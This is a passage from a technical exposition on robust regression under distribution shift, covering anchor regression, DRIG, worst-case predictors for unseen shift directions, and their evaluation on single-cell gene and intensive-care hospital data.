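The risk then takes three steps to derive. All candidate models agree on the reference distribution, so they give β the same reference error R_0(β). A test shift with second moment M adds (β − β^S − α)ᵀM(β − β^S − α), as in the derivation of the robust predictor. Since M_seen ignores α and R ignores β^S, the robust risk under the candidate model is

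R_0(β) + γ(β − β^S)ᵀM_seen(β − β^S) + γ'‖Rᵀ(β − α)‖².

Only the last term depends on α. It is largest when α has length C_ker and points in the direction opposite to the part of β along R. The worst-case robust risk is therefore

R_0(β) + γ(β − β^S)ᵀM_seen(β − β^S) + γ'(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)².

The first term is the reference error. The second is an invariance penalty that pulls β towards the causal coefficient in the seen directions. These two terms form the DRIG objective, or the anchor regression objective if the training shifts are fixed displacements. The third term penalises any use of the unidentified directions.

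As γ grows, the best achievable error levels off, because the predictor can match the causal coefficient in the seen directions. The third term, however, is at least γ'C_ker² for every β, so unless C_ker is zero, the error of every predictor grows at least linearly with γ', the size of the unseen shift.

### Why the best predictor drops unseen directions

Multiplying out the third term gives

γ'C_ker² + 2γ'C_ker‖Rᵀβ‖ + γ'‖Rᵀβ‖².

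The constant applies to every predictor. The last part is a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without making them zero. The middle part is an unsquared length, so it has a kink at zero, like the lasso penalty. Once γ' is large enough, the middle part exceeds any reduction in reference error from using an unseen direction, and the best predictor has Rᵀβ = 0.

Let C = 2 in the example. Since the first coefficient is 1, b lies between −√3 and √3, and C_ker is √3, or about 1.73. With β₂ for the predictor's second coefficient, the terms that involve it are

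(β₂ − 1.5)² + γ'(1.73 + |β₂|)².

For small γ' the minimum is at

β₂ = (1.5 − 1.73γ')/(1 + γ').

This reaches zero at γ' = 1.5/1.73 = 0.87 and the coefficient stays there for all larger values.

The table compares this predictor with three earlier methods. All four are evaluated under the bound with γM_seen = 3.125 in the first direction. Anchor regression and DRIG use γ = 5.

| γ' | Best β₂ | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Worst-case robust predictor |
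|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.88 | 1.79 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 6.06 | 5.97 | 5.91 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 21.73 | 21.64 | 21.58 | 8.94 |

The earlier methods all keep a coefficient of 1.5 on the second covariate. Their errors rise by (1.73 + 1.5)² = 10.4 for each unit of γ', and the differences between them are negligible when γ' is large. Once the best predictor drops the second covariate, its error rises by 3 per unit.

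For small unseen shifts, the best possible error also rises at a rate of 10.4, so DRIG is nearly optimal there. Its excess over the best error is 10.4γ'²/(1 + γ'), which is 0.09 at γ' = 0.1. Anchor regression and pooled least squares add the losses they already have in the seen direction, 0.05 and 0.14 respectively. Kostin and colleagues find that anchor regression has no better rate than least squares when the test environment shifts only in unseen directions (γ = 0).

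Protecting against shifts in the seen directions can make an unseen shift more damaging. Suppose the noise terms of the two covariates have correlation 0.5. As DRIG reduces the weight on the first covariate, it shifts some weight to the second, because the second now carries information about the first. The error then rises by 10.2 per unit of γ' for DRIG and by 9.9 for pooled least squares. On the gene data in the next section, both methods that protect against seen shifts also did worse than least squares under unseen shifts.

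A predictor can ignore a direction without dropping a covariate. If the training environments shift both covariates by equal amounts, the unseen direction is (1, −1), and a predictor that ignores it gives the two covariates equal coefficients. Unseen directions left out of R are not penalised, so a third covariate that the analyst expects to stay unshifted at test time would keep its coefficient, including the spurious part.

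### The published threshold

Kostin and colleagues give a formula for the value of γ' above which the best predictor drops the directions in R:

(κ + 1)‖RRᵀΣ^S_ηξ‖ / C_ker.

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_η, and Σ^S_ηξ is the noise covariance in the candidate model with α = 0. In the example, κ is 1 and Σ^S_ηξ is (0.5, 1.5), so the formula gives 2 × 1.5/1.73 = 1.73. The direct calculation gave 0.87. The results differ because the proof omits a factor of 2 from the derivative of the squared penalty. The published value is sufficient in this example but twice as large as necessary.

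It can also be too small. If the covariate noises are correlated and the second entry of Σ^S_ηξ is zero, the formula gives a threshold of zero. Yet least squares still uses the second covariate because of its correlation with the first, and for small enough γ' so does the best predictor. The exact condition is

γ'C_ker ≥ ‖Rᵀ[Σ^S_ηξ − (Σ_η + γM_seen)(β − β^S)]‖,

evaluated at the best β among those that ignore R. It is easy to check numerically.

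### How much depends on the norm bound

The slopes of 10.4 and 3 belong to the least favourable model, in which b is −1.73. The data in the example come from a model with b = 1. In that model, a second coefficient of 1.5 is off by only 0.5, and DRIG at γ' = 2 has an error of 1.19. The worst-case robust predictor, which sets that coefficient to zero, has an error of 4.94.

Dropping the second covariate helps only if b is below 0.75, meaning that more than half of the least-squares coefficient is spurious. The shift must also have a second moment above 0.75/(0.75 − b). If b is zero, for example, dropping it helps once the second moment exceeds 1.

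The user chooses C, and the training data do not set an upper limit for it. Kostin and colleagues ask for a value that the length of β* is very unlikely to exceed. The next table shows how the choice of C affects the example.

| C | Slope of the best predictor | Slope of least squares and DRIG | γ' at which β₂ reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1 | 6.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 10.4 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 24 | 40.9 | 0.31 |
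| 10 | 99 | 131.1 | 0.15 |

The first row sets C to the true length of β*, the smallest value for which the guarantee holds. A cautious analyst who picks a large C drops the covariate even at very small shifts. This makes the worst-case error only about a quarter lower than that of least squares, and it is still very large.

The bound also depends on units. If the first covariate is recorded on a scale that makes its values ten times larger, its coefficient falls to 0.1, C_ker rises from 1.73 to 2.00, and β₂ now reaches zero at γ' = 0.75, even though the second covariate has not changed. On a scale that makes the first coefficient 3, no model satisfies C = 2. Rescaling can also change which directions are perpendicular to the seen ones. Standardising the covariates in the reference fixes a convention, but causal coefficients may not be comparable in standardised units.

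A more basic objection is that limiting the length of β* treats zero as the most central value of b, which is why the best predictor shrinks to zero. One could instead limit the variance of the response noise, which is (b − 1.5)² + 0.75 in a candidate model with second coefficient b. At b = −1.73 this variance is 11.2, although the variance of Y in the reference is only 5. The least favourable model thus needs very large noise, much of which happens to be cancelled by the second covariate's causal effect, so that the two combined have a variance of only 3.

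If the analyst rules out noise with a larger variance than Y, b lies between −0.56 and 3.56. This interval is centred on 1.5, so the second coefficient that minimises the worst-case error is 1.5 for every γ', and DRIG is optimal. The training data support both analyses equally well, so the choice between keeping and dropping the covariate depends on which bound is more credible.

Knowing the sign of b also helps. If C is 2 and b can't be negative, b lies between 0 and 1.73. The best choice under large shifts is then the midpoint, 0.87, which gives a slope of only 0.75.

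### Estimating the predictor

The method takes data from several environments, the two strengths γ and γ', the bound C and, if available, a matrix that describes the expected test shifts. It has four steps.

1. Estimate S from the differences between the environments' second moments and the reference's. Estimate β^S by projecting the γ → ∞ limit of anchor regression or DRIG onto S.
2. Choose M_seen and R. The default for M_seen is DRIG's weighted average of differences, and the default for RRᵀ is the projection onto all unseen directions. If the user supplies a matrix of test shifts, split it into a seen and an unseen part.
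3. Compute C_ker from C and the estimate of β^S.
4. Minimise the sum of the average reference error and the two penalties. The objective is convex.

The first step is delicate because the estimated differences almost always have full rank in a sample, so every direction would count as seen if they were taken literally. With 100 observations per environment, the estimated second moment of the shift in the example's second covariate has a standard error of 0.2, although the true value is zero. The analyst has to treat small eigenvalues as zero or know the number of seen directions in advance, as with a known number of fixed shifts. Classifying an unseen direction as seen removes its penalty and relies on a noisy estimate of its coefficient, while the opposite mistake can discard a useful covariate.

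Kostin and colleagues prove that the estimator converges to the worst-case robust predictor if the estimates from the first two steps converge. For β^S, they rely on a result about the limit of anchor regression that they describe as conjectured.

They tested the estimator on simulated data with 15 covariates, a reference environment and six environments with fixed shifts in random directions, which left nine directions unseen. β* had length 10, and they chose its component in the unseen directions to point against the least-squares bias, the worst case for least squares.

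In the first experiment, the test shifts stayed within the seen directions, and γ rose from 0 to 10. The errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off, while that of least squares rose linearly. In the second, γ was fixed at 40 and the test environment also shifted in two unseen directions, with γ' between 0 and 2. All errors rose linearly, but those of anchor regression and least squares rose much faster than that of the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical minimum. These results confirm that the estimator works in finite samples when it is given the correct shift strengths and the model is the least favourable one. They do not show how it performs when the unseen part of β* is typical.

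The calculation can also help plan experiments. For any estimator, it gives the model under which an unseen shift would do the most harm, and Kostin and colleagues suggest using that model to choose the next intervention. In the example, one environment that shifts the second covariate, even slightly, would determine b in the population.

### Naming the directions in advance

The default choice of R covers every unseen direction, which may be far too many. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) examines the corresponding choice for researchers deciding where to run an experiment. In its simulations, a design that guarded against a named direction of shift outperformed alternatives that hedged in all directions when the shift came from the named direction. The paper acknowledges that knowing the direction in advance is unrealistic, but researchers can often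 name the threats that would matter most to their conclusions. An analyst could choose R in the same way and keep the covariates for which they can think of no plausible shift.

The analyst must still guess the size of the shift separately. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies shifts whose direction is known but whose size the analyst may misjudge, and compares the assumed size with the true one. In the example, assuming γ' = 1 when the second covariate does not shift adds 2.25 to the error, because the predictor drops a covariate that is still informative.

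### Bounds from a causal diagram

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, replace the linear model with a causal diagram. The diagram shows which variables influence which, where hidden confounders act, and which mechanisms may differ between each training environment and the test environment. A mechanism is the rule that produces a variable from its causes, together with the distribution of its noise. They seek the largest error a classifier can have under any model that reproduces the training distributions and is consistent with the diagram.

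For discrete variables this is a finite problem. If X and Y are binary, only four functions from X to Y exist: always 0, always 1, copy X and reverse X. However complicated its hidden variables, a model reduces to eight probabilities, one for each combination of an X value and a function. Matching the training data and sharing a mechanism between environments are linear constraints on these probabilities, so linear programming finds the worst-case error. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the general version of this bound is tight. A norm bound like C is unnecessary because a classifier's error rate can't exceed 1.

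One of their examples has ten binary causes of Y. Y is 1 when an odd number of the causes are 1, except that noise reverses it in 20% of cases. A variable W almost always equals this noise in training, but its mechanism may change. Another variable, Z, copies Y in 90% of cases and W otherwise, and its mechanism is the same everywhere. A classifier based on the causes and W errs in 1% and 4% of cases in the two training environments, but in 49% in a test environment where W has become random. The causal classifier errs in 20% of cases everywhere. A classifier based on Z alone errs in 3% to 5% of cases, and never in more than 10%, whatever happens to W. Z is the safest predictor here even though it is an effect of Y, and the analyst can recognise that it is safe only because the diagram guarantees that its mechanism won't change.

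For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network, and environments that share a mechanism share its network. They take any part of the test distribution known to be unchanged directly from the training data. The algorithm then searches over the remaining mechanisms to maximise the classifier's error.

The search can stop short of the true maximum, so its bound can be too optimistic. In the example, it found a worst-case error of 90% for the classifier that uses W. But the diagram allows W to become the exact opposite of the noise it used to copy, and the classifier would then be wrong every time.

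A second algorithm uses this search to train a classifier. It finds the worst test environment for the current classifier, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier to minimise its largest error over all environments generated so far. On the coloured digits, the first generated environment linked colour almost perfectly to the label, so the classifier learned to use colour. The search then produced an environment with the opposite link. After training on both, the classifier ignored colour and had a worst-case error of about 25%, the best possible. The estimated worst-case errors were 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM. Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that the comparison is unequal because only their method receives the diagram.

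Kostin and colleagues consider the two approaches related and theirs more agnostic, since it requires no diagram. But it does assume a linear response, purely additive shifts and a value for C. Which set of assumptions is weaker depends on the problem. For example, a doctor may know which hospital practices differ but be unable to bound a coefficient vector.

### Nonlinear functions outside the training range

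If the response is linear, a coefficient that holds in one range of the covariates holds everywhere. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) drops the linearity assumption and models the response as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ may be confounded with X.

Their work distinguishes two easily confused problems, confounding and the limited range of the training data. In the two-covariate example, the training data contain all values of the second covariate, but confounding hides its effect. In a nonlinear problem, the analyst may know f perfectly within the range of the training data, for instance from a valid instrument, but know nothing about it outside that range.

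If f is only known to be continuous, the second gap rules out a worst-case guarantee. For any predictor and any amount, there is a continuous function that agrees with f throughout the training range and differs from the predictor by that amount outside it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the predictor's worst-case error can then exceed the best possible worst-case error by an arbitrarily large amount, provided the test shifts reach a region of positive size outside the training range.

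A limit on how steep f can be restores a partial guarantee. Suppose its slope never exceeds K, and let D be the greatest distance from a possible test point to the nearest training point. For additive shifts, and a predictor that is optimal for one of the models that fit the data, the excess worst-case error is at most

12D²K² + 32DKσ_ξ.

With K = 2 and σ_ξ = 1, the bound is 6.9 at a distance of 0.1 and 44 at a distance of 0.5. The causal coefficient's error in the running example is 1, so the bound is useful only very close to the training data.

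If we assume that f continues as a straight line beyond the training range, its values inside the range determine it everywhere, so the test distribution can be arbitrarily far from the training distribution. Christiansen and colleagues use this assumption in their estimator, NILE, which fits a smooth curve within an interval using an instrument and extends it linearly on both sides. The assumption can't be tested on the training data, because they don't cover the region where it applies.

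Even a linear f is not enough if the shift depends on an anchor Q in an unknown nonlinear way. Let X = g(Q) + η, where g is only known to be continuous, and let a test environment set the anchor to values outside the training range. The analyst then knows how far the anchor has moved but not how far the covariates have. Under hidden confounding, every predictor except the causal one can have an arbitrarily large excess error, while the causal coefficient's error doesn't depend on the shift. Anchor regression avoids this problem by assuming that g is linear, so that doubling the anchor doubles the shift. If the anchor is a hospital label, no such rule gives the shift for a hospital absent from the training data, and its size has to come from another source, such as covariates recorded there.

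## Adapting to a target population, and results on gene and hospital data (2023 to 2026)

The guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG take the strength parameter γ and the weights w_e as given, but in practice the analyst has to choose them, with or without data from the population where the predictor will be used.

### Choosing γ without target data

An analyst without target data can choose γ by judging how large future shifts might be. In the running example, an analyst who expects shifts with up to twice the second moment seen in the second environment would choose M = 2.5, which gives γ = 4 with equal weights. Anchor regression also lets the analyst interpret γ as a quantile of the error, if future shifts resemble past ones.

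A γ derived only from the expected size of the shift can be far off if the model also has a conventional penalty on the size of its coefficients. Londschien and colleagues added such a penalty, with weight λ, to anchor regression on their intensive-care data. When they raised λ tenfold, the γ that worked best in the target hospital fell about tenfold, and they know of no explanation for this.

The alternative is to cross-validate on whole held-out environments and choose the γ with the smallest average error. In the intensive-care data, this typically gave a value between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider such values reasonable for another general adult unit but too small for very different populations, such as a children's hospital.

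Minimising the largest held-out error fits the worst-case aim better than minimising the average, but it fails when some environments are noisier than others. Suppose one held-out environment has a covariate shift with second moment 5, and another has no shift but extra response noise of variance 2. Reference least squares, with a coefficient of 2.5, has errors of 2.00 and 2.75, while DRIG with γ = 5 has errors of 0.97 and 2.89. Least squares would be selected because its largest error is smaller, even though DRIG halves the error in the shifted environment.

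### DRIG-A: matching the target's second moments

A new hospital can often supply covariates before outcomes. Shen and colleagues give the example of predicting heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care. The covariates are available immediately, but the outcomes arrive two days later, so most of the early target data are unlabelled. DRIG-A uses these data to choose γ and the weights together.

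DRIG depends on γ and the weights only through the products c_e = γw_e, and its extrapolated second moments are

J_xx = G_0 + Σ_e c_e(G_e − G_0) and J_xy = Z_0 + Σ_e c_e(Z_e − Z_0),

where G_e = E[X_eX_eᵀ] and Z_e = E[X_eY_e] as before, and J_yy combines the values of E[Y_e²] in the same way. With n_u unlabelled and n_l labelled target observations, DRIG-A chooses the nonnegative c_e that minimise

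n_u‖J_xx − Ĝ‖² + n_l(2‖J_xy − Ẑ‖² + (J_yy − q̂)²).

Here Ĝ, Ẑ and q̂ are the target's sample averages of XXᵀ, XY and Y², and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The problem is convex and still has a solution when there are no labels.

Suppose the target in the running example has a covariate shift with second moment 5, so E[X²] = 6. Without any labels, DRIG-A solves 1 + 1.25c = 6 and gets c = 4, or γ = 8 with equal weights. The resulting coefficient, 12.5/6 = 2.08, gives the best linear predictor for this target.

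The result depends on what caused the change in X. If the target's covariate is unshifted but the device recording it adds independent noise with second moment 5, E[X²] is again 6 and DRIG-A again returns 2.08. That coefficient gives a prediction error of 22.6, whereas 0.42 would give 6.0. Target labels would make the problem detectable, but DRIG-A could not correct it, because every value of c gives a coefficient between 2 and 2.5.

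With several covariates, the fit is usually imperfect even without measurement error. DRIG-A has one free parameter per shifted environment, while the second-moment matrix of nine covariates and a response has 55 distinct entries. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG-A minimises the worst-case error over the robustness set defined by the chosen c_e, but that set depends on the target sample and may not contain the target.

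### DRIG-A+: a matrix of strengths

DRIG-A+ replaces γ by a symmetric matrix Γ_x for the covariates and a number γ_y for the response. With an unshifted reference, it minimises

R_0(β) + Σ_e w_e(E[(γ_yY_e − βᵀΓ_xX_e)²] − E[(γ_yY_0 − βᵀΓ_xX_0)²]).

Ordinary DRIG with strength γ is the case Γ_x = √γ I and γ_y = √γ. (Shen and colleagues write γ instead of √γ, but the factor is squared along with the error.) The unlabelled data determine Γ_x, which can have many entries, and the labelled data only have to determine γ_y.

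In the running example, matching E[X²] = 6 gives Γ_x = 2.83. Using the labels to match E[XY] then gives γ_y = 2.83 and a coefficient of 2.08 under a true covariate shift, or γ_y = 0 and a coefficient of 0.42 under measurement error. Each coefficient is the best value for its case.

This flexibility changes the robustness set. A training shift a in the covariate now corresponds to a covariate shift of Γ_x a and a response shift of 2(γ_y − Γ_x)a. When γ_y = 0, the response shift is −2 times the covariate shift, which is how measurement error appears in this model. In general, the set depends on the unknown structural coefficients, so the analyst cannot write it down.

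It also costs the method its causal interpretation. If Γ_x and γ_y grow in fixed proportion, and the training environments shift only the covariates and in every direction, the solution approaches

γ_yΓ_x⁻¹β*

instead of β*. With γ_y half as large as Γ_x in the running example, the limit is 1. DRIG-A+ therefore suits an analyst who wants good predictions in one target population, and its coefficients say little about what an intervention would do.

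Shen and colleagues compare DRIG-A+ with least squares on the target data. Let d be the difference between E[XY] in the target and in the reference. Their theorem requires at least two covariates, bounded second moments, a bound on the length of the coefficients, and

Cov(XY) ≻ ddᵀ

in the target, meaning that the difference is positive definite. Then there are numbers N_u and N_l such that DRIG-A+ has a smaller expected test error whenever there are at least N_u unlabelled and at most N_l labelled observations. The theorem treats the training distributions as known.

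The reason is a trade-off between bias and noise. Least squares estimates one product E[X_jY] per covariate from the labels, while DRIG-A+ estimates a single number. The condition requires the noise in a single labelled observation to exceed the bias from using the reference's products unchanged. More labels reduce the noise but not the bias of DRIG-A+. The theorem gives no value for N_l, which could be as small as 1, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when the advantage is large.

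The competitor in the theorem is also weaker than its name suggests. It multiplies the inverse of Ĝ, computed from the unlabelled data, by Ẑ, computed from the labelled data. This is useful when there are fewer labels than covariates, because ordinary least squares on the labelled data then has no unique solution. With more labels it is inefficient. In the running example, with a normal covariate shift of second moment 5 and 20 labels, its standard error is about 0.66 even with unlimited unlabelled data, compared with 0.09 for ordinary least squares on the same 20 observations.

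### A gene study with interventions on every observed gene

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on single-cell measurements of gene activity from the human cell line RPE1. The experimenters had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to perturb one gene at a time. Shen and colleagues kept the ten most active genes and predicted one of them from the other nine. The training data had 11,485 observational cells, in which no gene was perturbed, and ten interventional environments of 100 to 500 cells each. In each environment, a different one of the ten genes was perturbed, including the response.

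Shen and colleagues had hundreds of further environments for testing, each with a perturbation of a gene outside the ten, and kept the 50 in which reference least squares had the largest errors. They published the results only as boxplots. DRIG's worst error across the 50 environments and every quantile in the boxplots fell as γ rose, and the worst error changed little once γ exceeded 5. Anchor regression followed the same pattern with a larger worst error, and group DRO did worse than both. In direct comparisons, DRIG also had the smaller error in most environments, especially at larger γ.

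The choice of test environments favours these results. In the running example, reference least squares beats DRIG with γ = 5 when the test shift's second moment is below 0.61. The study keeps only the environments where reference least squares does worst, which removes such cases. It also selects environments where that method's error is high by chance, because the same cells are used for selection and evaluation. The study therefore gives evidence about large shifts but does not show how much accuracy DRIG gives up in the other environments. The comparison of DRIG with anchor regression is more informative, because the selection used neither method.

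To test the adaptive versions, Shen and colleagues pooled the 50 environments into one target population and drew labelled samples of different sizes from it. With relatively few labels, DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ had smaller errors than every method that used only training data, including DRIG with γ = 10. DRIG-A+ did best and was more stable than target least squares, though its advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. These results, too, appear only in a figure.

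### A gene study with one intervention in training

Kostin and colleagues used data on another cell line, K562, from the same publication. They selected 28 genes that were active in all observational cells and predicted each one from three covariates, the other genes most strongly associated with it. Each target had three interventional environments, one per covariate, and they trained on one at a time. A training set consisted of 10,691 observational cells and only 20 cells in which one covariate had been knocked down, meaning its activity had been reduced.

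In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from unseen interventions on the other two covariates, and the rest were new cells from the same intervention. To vary the strength of the shift, Kostin and colleagues kept between 10% and 90% of the shifted cells, choosing those in which the activity of the knocked-down gene was closest to its observational mean. This selects cells by the value of the covariate itself, so the weaker shifts are not exactly smaller additive shifts.

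Anchor regression and DRIG had the smallest errors when the test set contained no unseen interventions. When it contained any, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and their errors rose sharply with the strength of the shift. The error of the worst-case robust predictor, which also penalises unseen directions, stayed relatively stable, and its lead grew with the share of unseen interventions. The published results are curves averaged over the 28 targets and three training sets, without a table of values.

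The worst-case robust predictor used strict settings: γ = 50, C_ker = 1 and a bound that treats all directions alike. In the two-covariate example of the previous section, the best predictor under C_ker = 1 drops the unseen covariate once the unseen shift's second moment reaches 1.5. If the strength for unseen directions was also 50, the estimator probably made little use of the two covariates that did not shift in training. That would explain why it was stable and why it did not come first when no unseen shift occurred.

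### Why the two gene studies differ

| | RPE1 study | K562 study |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1 | 28 |
| Covariates per target | 9 | 3 |
| Observational training cells | 11,485 | 10,691 |
| Training interventions | 10, one on each observed gene | 1, on one covariate |
| Cells per training intervention | 100 to 500 | 20 |
| Test interventions | Genes outside the ten | The same covariate or the other two |
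| Reported errors | Spread over the 50 hardest environments | Averages over targets and training sets |

The most likely explanation is that the training interventions cover more directions of covariate shift in the RPE1 study than in the K562 study. In a linear additive model, an intervention on one gene moves the covariates along one direction, involving that gene and those downstream of it. The ten interventions in the RPE1 study shift the noise term of every observed gene, including the response. A perturbation of a hidden gene can then produce a larger shift or a new combination of shifts, but not a shift in an entirely unseen direction. In the K562 study, one intervention on three covariates leaves two directions in which the training data cannot separate cause from confounding.

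Results within the K562 study support this explanation. Its four mixtures use the same targets, methods and training data and differ only in the share of unseen interventions, yet the ranking reverses across them. Differences in cell line or number of covariates cannot explain this reversal.

Other differences may still affect the size of the errors. With 20 shifted cells, any estimate of how the shift changes the relation between genes is imprecise, and a large γ magnifies that imprecision. The K562 study's averages also include many mild cases of the kind the RPE1 selection removed.

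The values of γ are not comparable either, because the protection they give depends on the weights. Kostin and colleagues define the weights as shares of the data, which gives the 20 shifted cells a weight of 0.0019. With that weight, γ = 50 protects against only 0.09 times the second moment of the training shift, whereas with equal weights it would protect against 25 times. In the RPE1 study, equal weights and γ = 10 would multiply the second moment of each training shift by 0.91. Any report of γ should therefore include the weights.

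### A small hospital study

Shen and colleagues also predicted the average heart rate of intensive-care patients between 48 and 72 hours after admission, using 31 clinical measurements and demographic variables. The training data were 784 observations from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals, divided into four regions that served as environments. The test data were 67 observations from MIMIC-III, which covers a single Boston hospital that is not part of eICU.

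No region satisfied the reference condition, so the exact robustness theorem did not apply. Over a range of γ, DRIG still had a smaller test error than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled least squares. DRIG also did better on the patients with the largest errors. As in the gene study, Shen and colleagues show these results only in figures.

The result is encouraging but imprecise. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error over 67 patients has a standard error of about 17% of its value. Comparing methods on the same patients cancels part of this noise, but the study still has only one test hospital. The training data are also limited for a method that compares second moments, since each region averages about 196 observations and its second-moment matrix has 528 distinct entries.

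### Anchor regression across nine intensive-care databases

The study by Londschien and colleagues is much larger, with about 10 million observations from nine databases. They treated six as core databases and set aside three that differ greatly from the rest: NWICU, which records data less densely; PICdb, which comes from a children's hospital; and Zigong, which contains only patients with a suspected infection.

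| Database | Country | Years | Patients | Time points labelled as preceding circulatory failure | Mean log creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 19,993 | 9.3% | 0.22 |
| eICU | United States | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | 17.8% | 0.23 |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | 5.2% | 0.12 |
| MIMIC-III (part) | United States | 2001–2008 | 27,337 | 13.4% | 0.23 |
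| MIMIC-IV | United States | 2008–2022 | 65,204 | 13.2% | 0.27 |
| SICdb | Austria | 2013–2021 | 21,403 | 3.9% | 0.12 |
| NWICU | United States | 2020–2022 | 22,969 | 15.1% | 0.25 |
| PICdb | China | 2010–2018 | 12,565 | 1.2% | −0.38 |
| Zigong | China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | 4.6% | 0.05 |

The models predicted four outcomes: the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours ahead, the logarithm of creatinine (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead, circulatory failure within 8 hours, and severe acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Circulatory failure means high lactate together with either low blood pressure or treatment to raise it. Each model had 100 to 200 covariates summarising a patient's recent measurements and treatments.

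For each core database, Londschien and colleagues trained on the other five. For the three very different databases, they trained on all six core databases. They used the database label as the anchor.

They also introduced a nonlinear version, anchor boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. For the numerical outcomes, each new tree fits every patient's residual plus (γ − 1) times the mean residual of the patient's database. The method then sets the values at the ends of the tree's branches to minimise the anchor objective exactly for that tree. An earlier version that didn't optimise these values diverged at γ of 50 or more, even with very small step sizes. For events, the method replaces squared error with a likelihood based on the normal distribution, because the logistic version of the objective is not convex. The worst-case theorem for linear anchor regression does not extend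 to the trees, but their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data, which limits extreme errors.

### How large the gains were

For creatinine, a γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error of anchor boosting by about 1% in eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU and by about 3% in PICdb. Linear anchor regression improved by 1% to 3% in SICdb, Zigong and PICdb, and by less in eICU and MIMIC-III. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure for rare events, by about 1% in some databases and 4% in PICdb. Results for lactate and circulatory failure appear only as curves, which show improvements in some databases but not others.

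These gains occur at favourable values of γ. An analyst without target data would have to choose γ using held-out databases, and the study found that this gives too small a value for the most different hospitals.

To show that a 1% gain can matter, Londschien and colleagues expressed it as a number of patients. They trained models on growing samples from the target hospital alone and recorded how many patients such a model needed to match the one trained on external data. The best γ roughly doubled that number for anchor boosting on MIMIC-III, and for linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong.

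In the running example, a modest reduction in a model's error nearly doubles the number of target observations needed to match it. In a target with a normal covariate shift of second moment 5, the best possible error is 0.96. Pooled least squares has an error of 1.26, which least squares on about 5 target observations can match. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has an error of 1.10, 13% lower, and matching it takes about 9 observations. The closer a model's error already is to the best possible, the smaller the percentage reduction needed to double the number of observations.

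Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest in the most unusual hospitals. The PICdb results support this if gains are measured as the percentage reduction in error. On the patient scale, PICdb's gain was relatively small, and eICU, one of the core databases, had one of the largest gains. Error differed between hospitals by much more than the penalty reduced it, so the hospital with the largest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift.

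With each of the other anchors tested for lactate, some γ above 1 also improved the linear predictions for SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. These anchors were the database label combined with admission type, insurance, ward and year, as well as patient identifiers and diagnosis codes. The result for diagnosis codes is surprising because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay, so they can depend on the covariates and the outcome, which the theory forbids for an anchor.

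The small heart-rate study found no improvement from anchor regression over pooled least squares. This does not contradict the larger study, because a sample of 67 patients could easily be too small to detect gains of 1% to 3%. The larger study did not test DRIG, so it does not show whether using the variances as well as the means would have helped.

### Refitting on target patients

Londschien and colleagues describe the predictions without any target data as rather poor, and they recommend refitting when a hospital can supply some labelled patients. For linear models, they minimise

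Σ_i (Y_i − βᵀX_i)² + α‖β − β_source‖²

over the target patients i, where β_source is the anchor regression coefficient from the external data. A large α keeps the solution close to the external model, and a small one lets the target patients decide. The full version also includes the conventional penalty on the size of β.

Adapting anchor boosting to the target patients keeps each tree's branches and updates only its leaf values. Each new leaf value is a weighted average of the old value and the value that best fits the target patients. Leaves that no target patient reaches keep their old values. Keeping the branches requires fewer target patients, because estimating a leaf value takes less data than deciding where to split.

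The amount of refitting and the external model's γ are both chosen by cross-validation on the target patients. A few labelled target patients can therefore help in choosing γ, for which held-out hospitals are a poor guide.

In the running example, suppose the hospital supplies 9 observations. Least squares on these and anchor regression with γ = 5 then have about the same expected error, 1.10. Averaging their coefficients equally reduces the error to 1.03, because it halves both the fixed bias of the external anchor regression coefficient and the random error of the local least squares coefficient.

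### When external data stop helping

The best approach depends on how many target patients are available. With very few, it is best to use the external model unchanged, because the sample is too small even to choose tuning parameters reliably. With more patients, refitting the external model gives the smallest error. With still more, a model trained only on the target hospital's data does at least as well.

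Londschien and colleagues estimated the boundaries by drawing 20 samples at each sample size, starting from 25 patients. For the core databases other than SICdb, the external model was worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and external data stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. SICdb and the three very different databases reached these points with far fewer local patients. In PICdb, the external model was worth only about 100 patients for predicting lactate or creatinine, so a hospital like that would soon do better with its own data, whatever the value of γ.

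Some of the upper boundaries are extrapolated from smooth curves that the authors fitted to the errors. AUMCdb, for example, has creatinine outcomes for only 8,946 patients, fewer than the 10,000 at which the range begins. The point at which external data become useless is therefore less certain than the value of the external model in small hospitals.

The boundary also depends on how the refitting works. In a linear model, α can shrink towards zero as local data accumulate, so refitting becomes almost the same as local training. Refitted trees keep the splits they learned from other hospitals, so new splits predict better once there are enough local patients.
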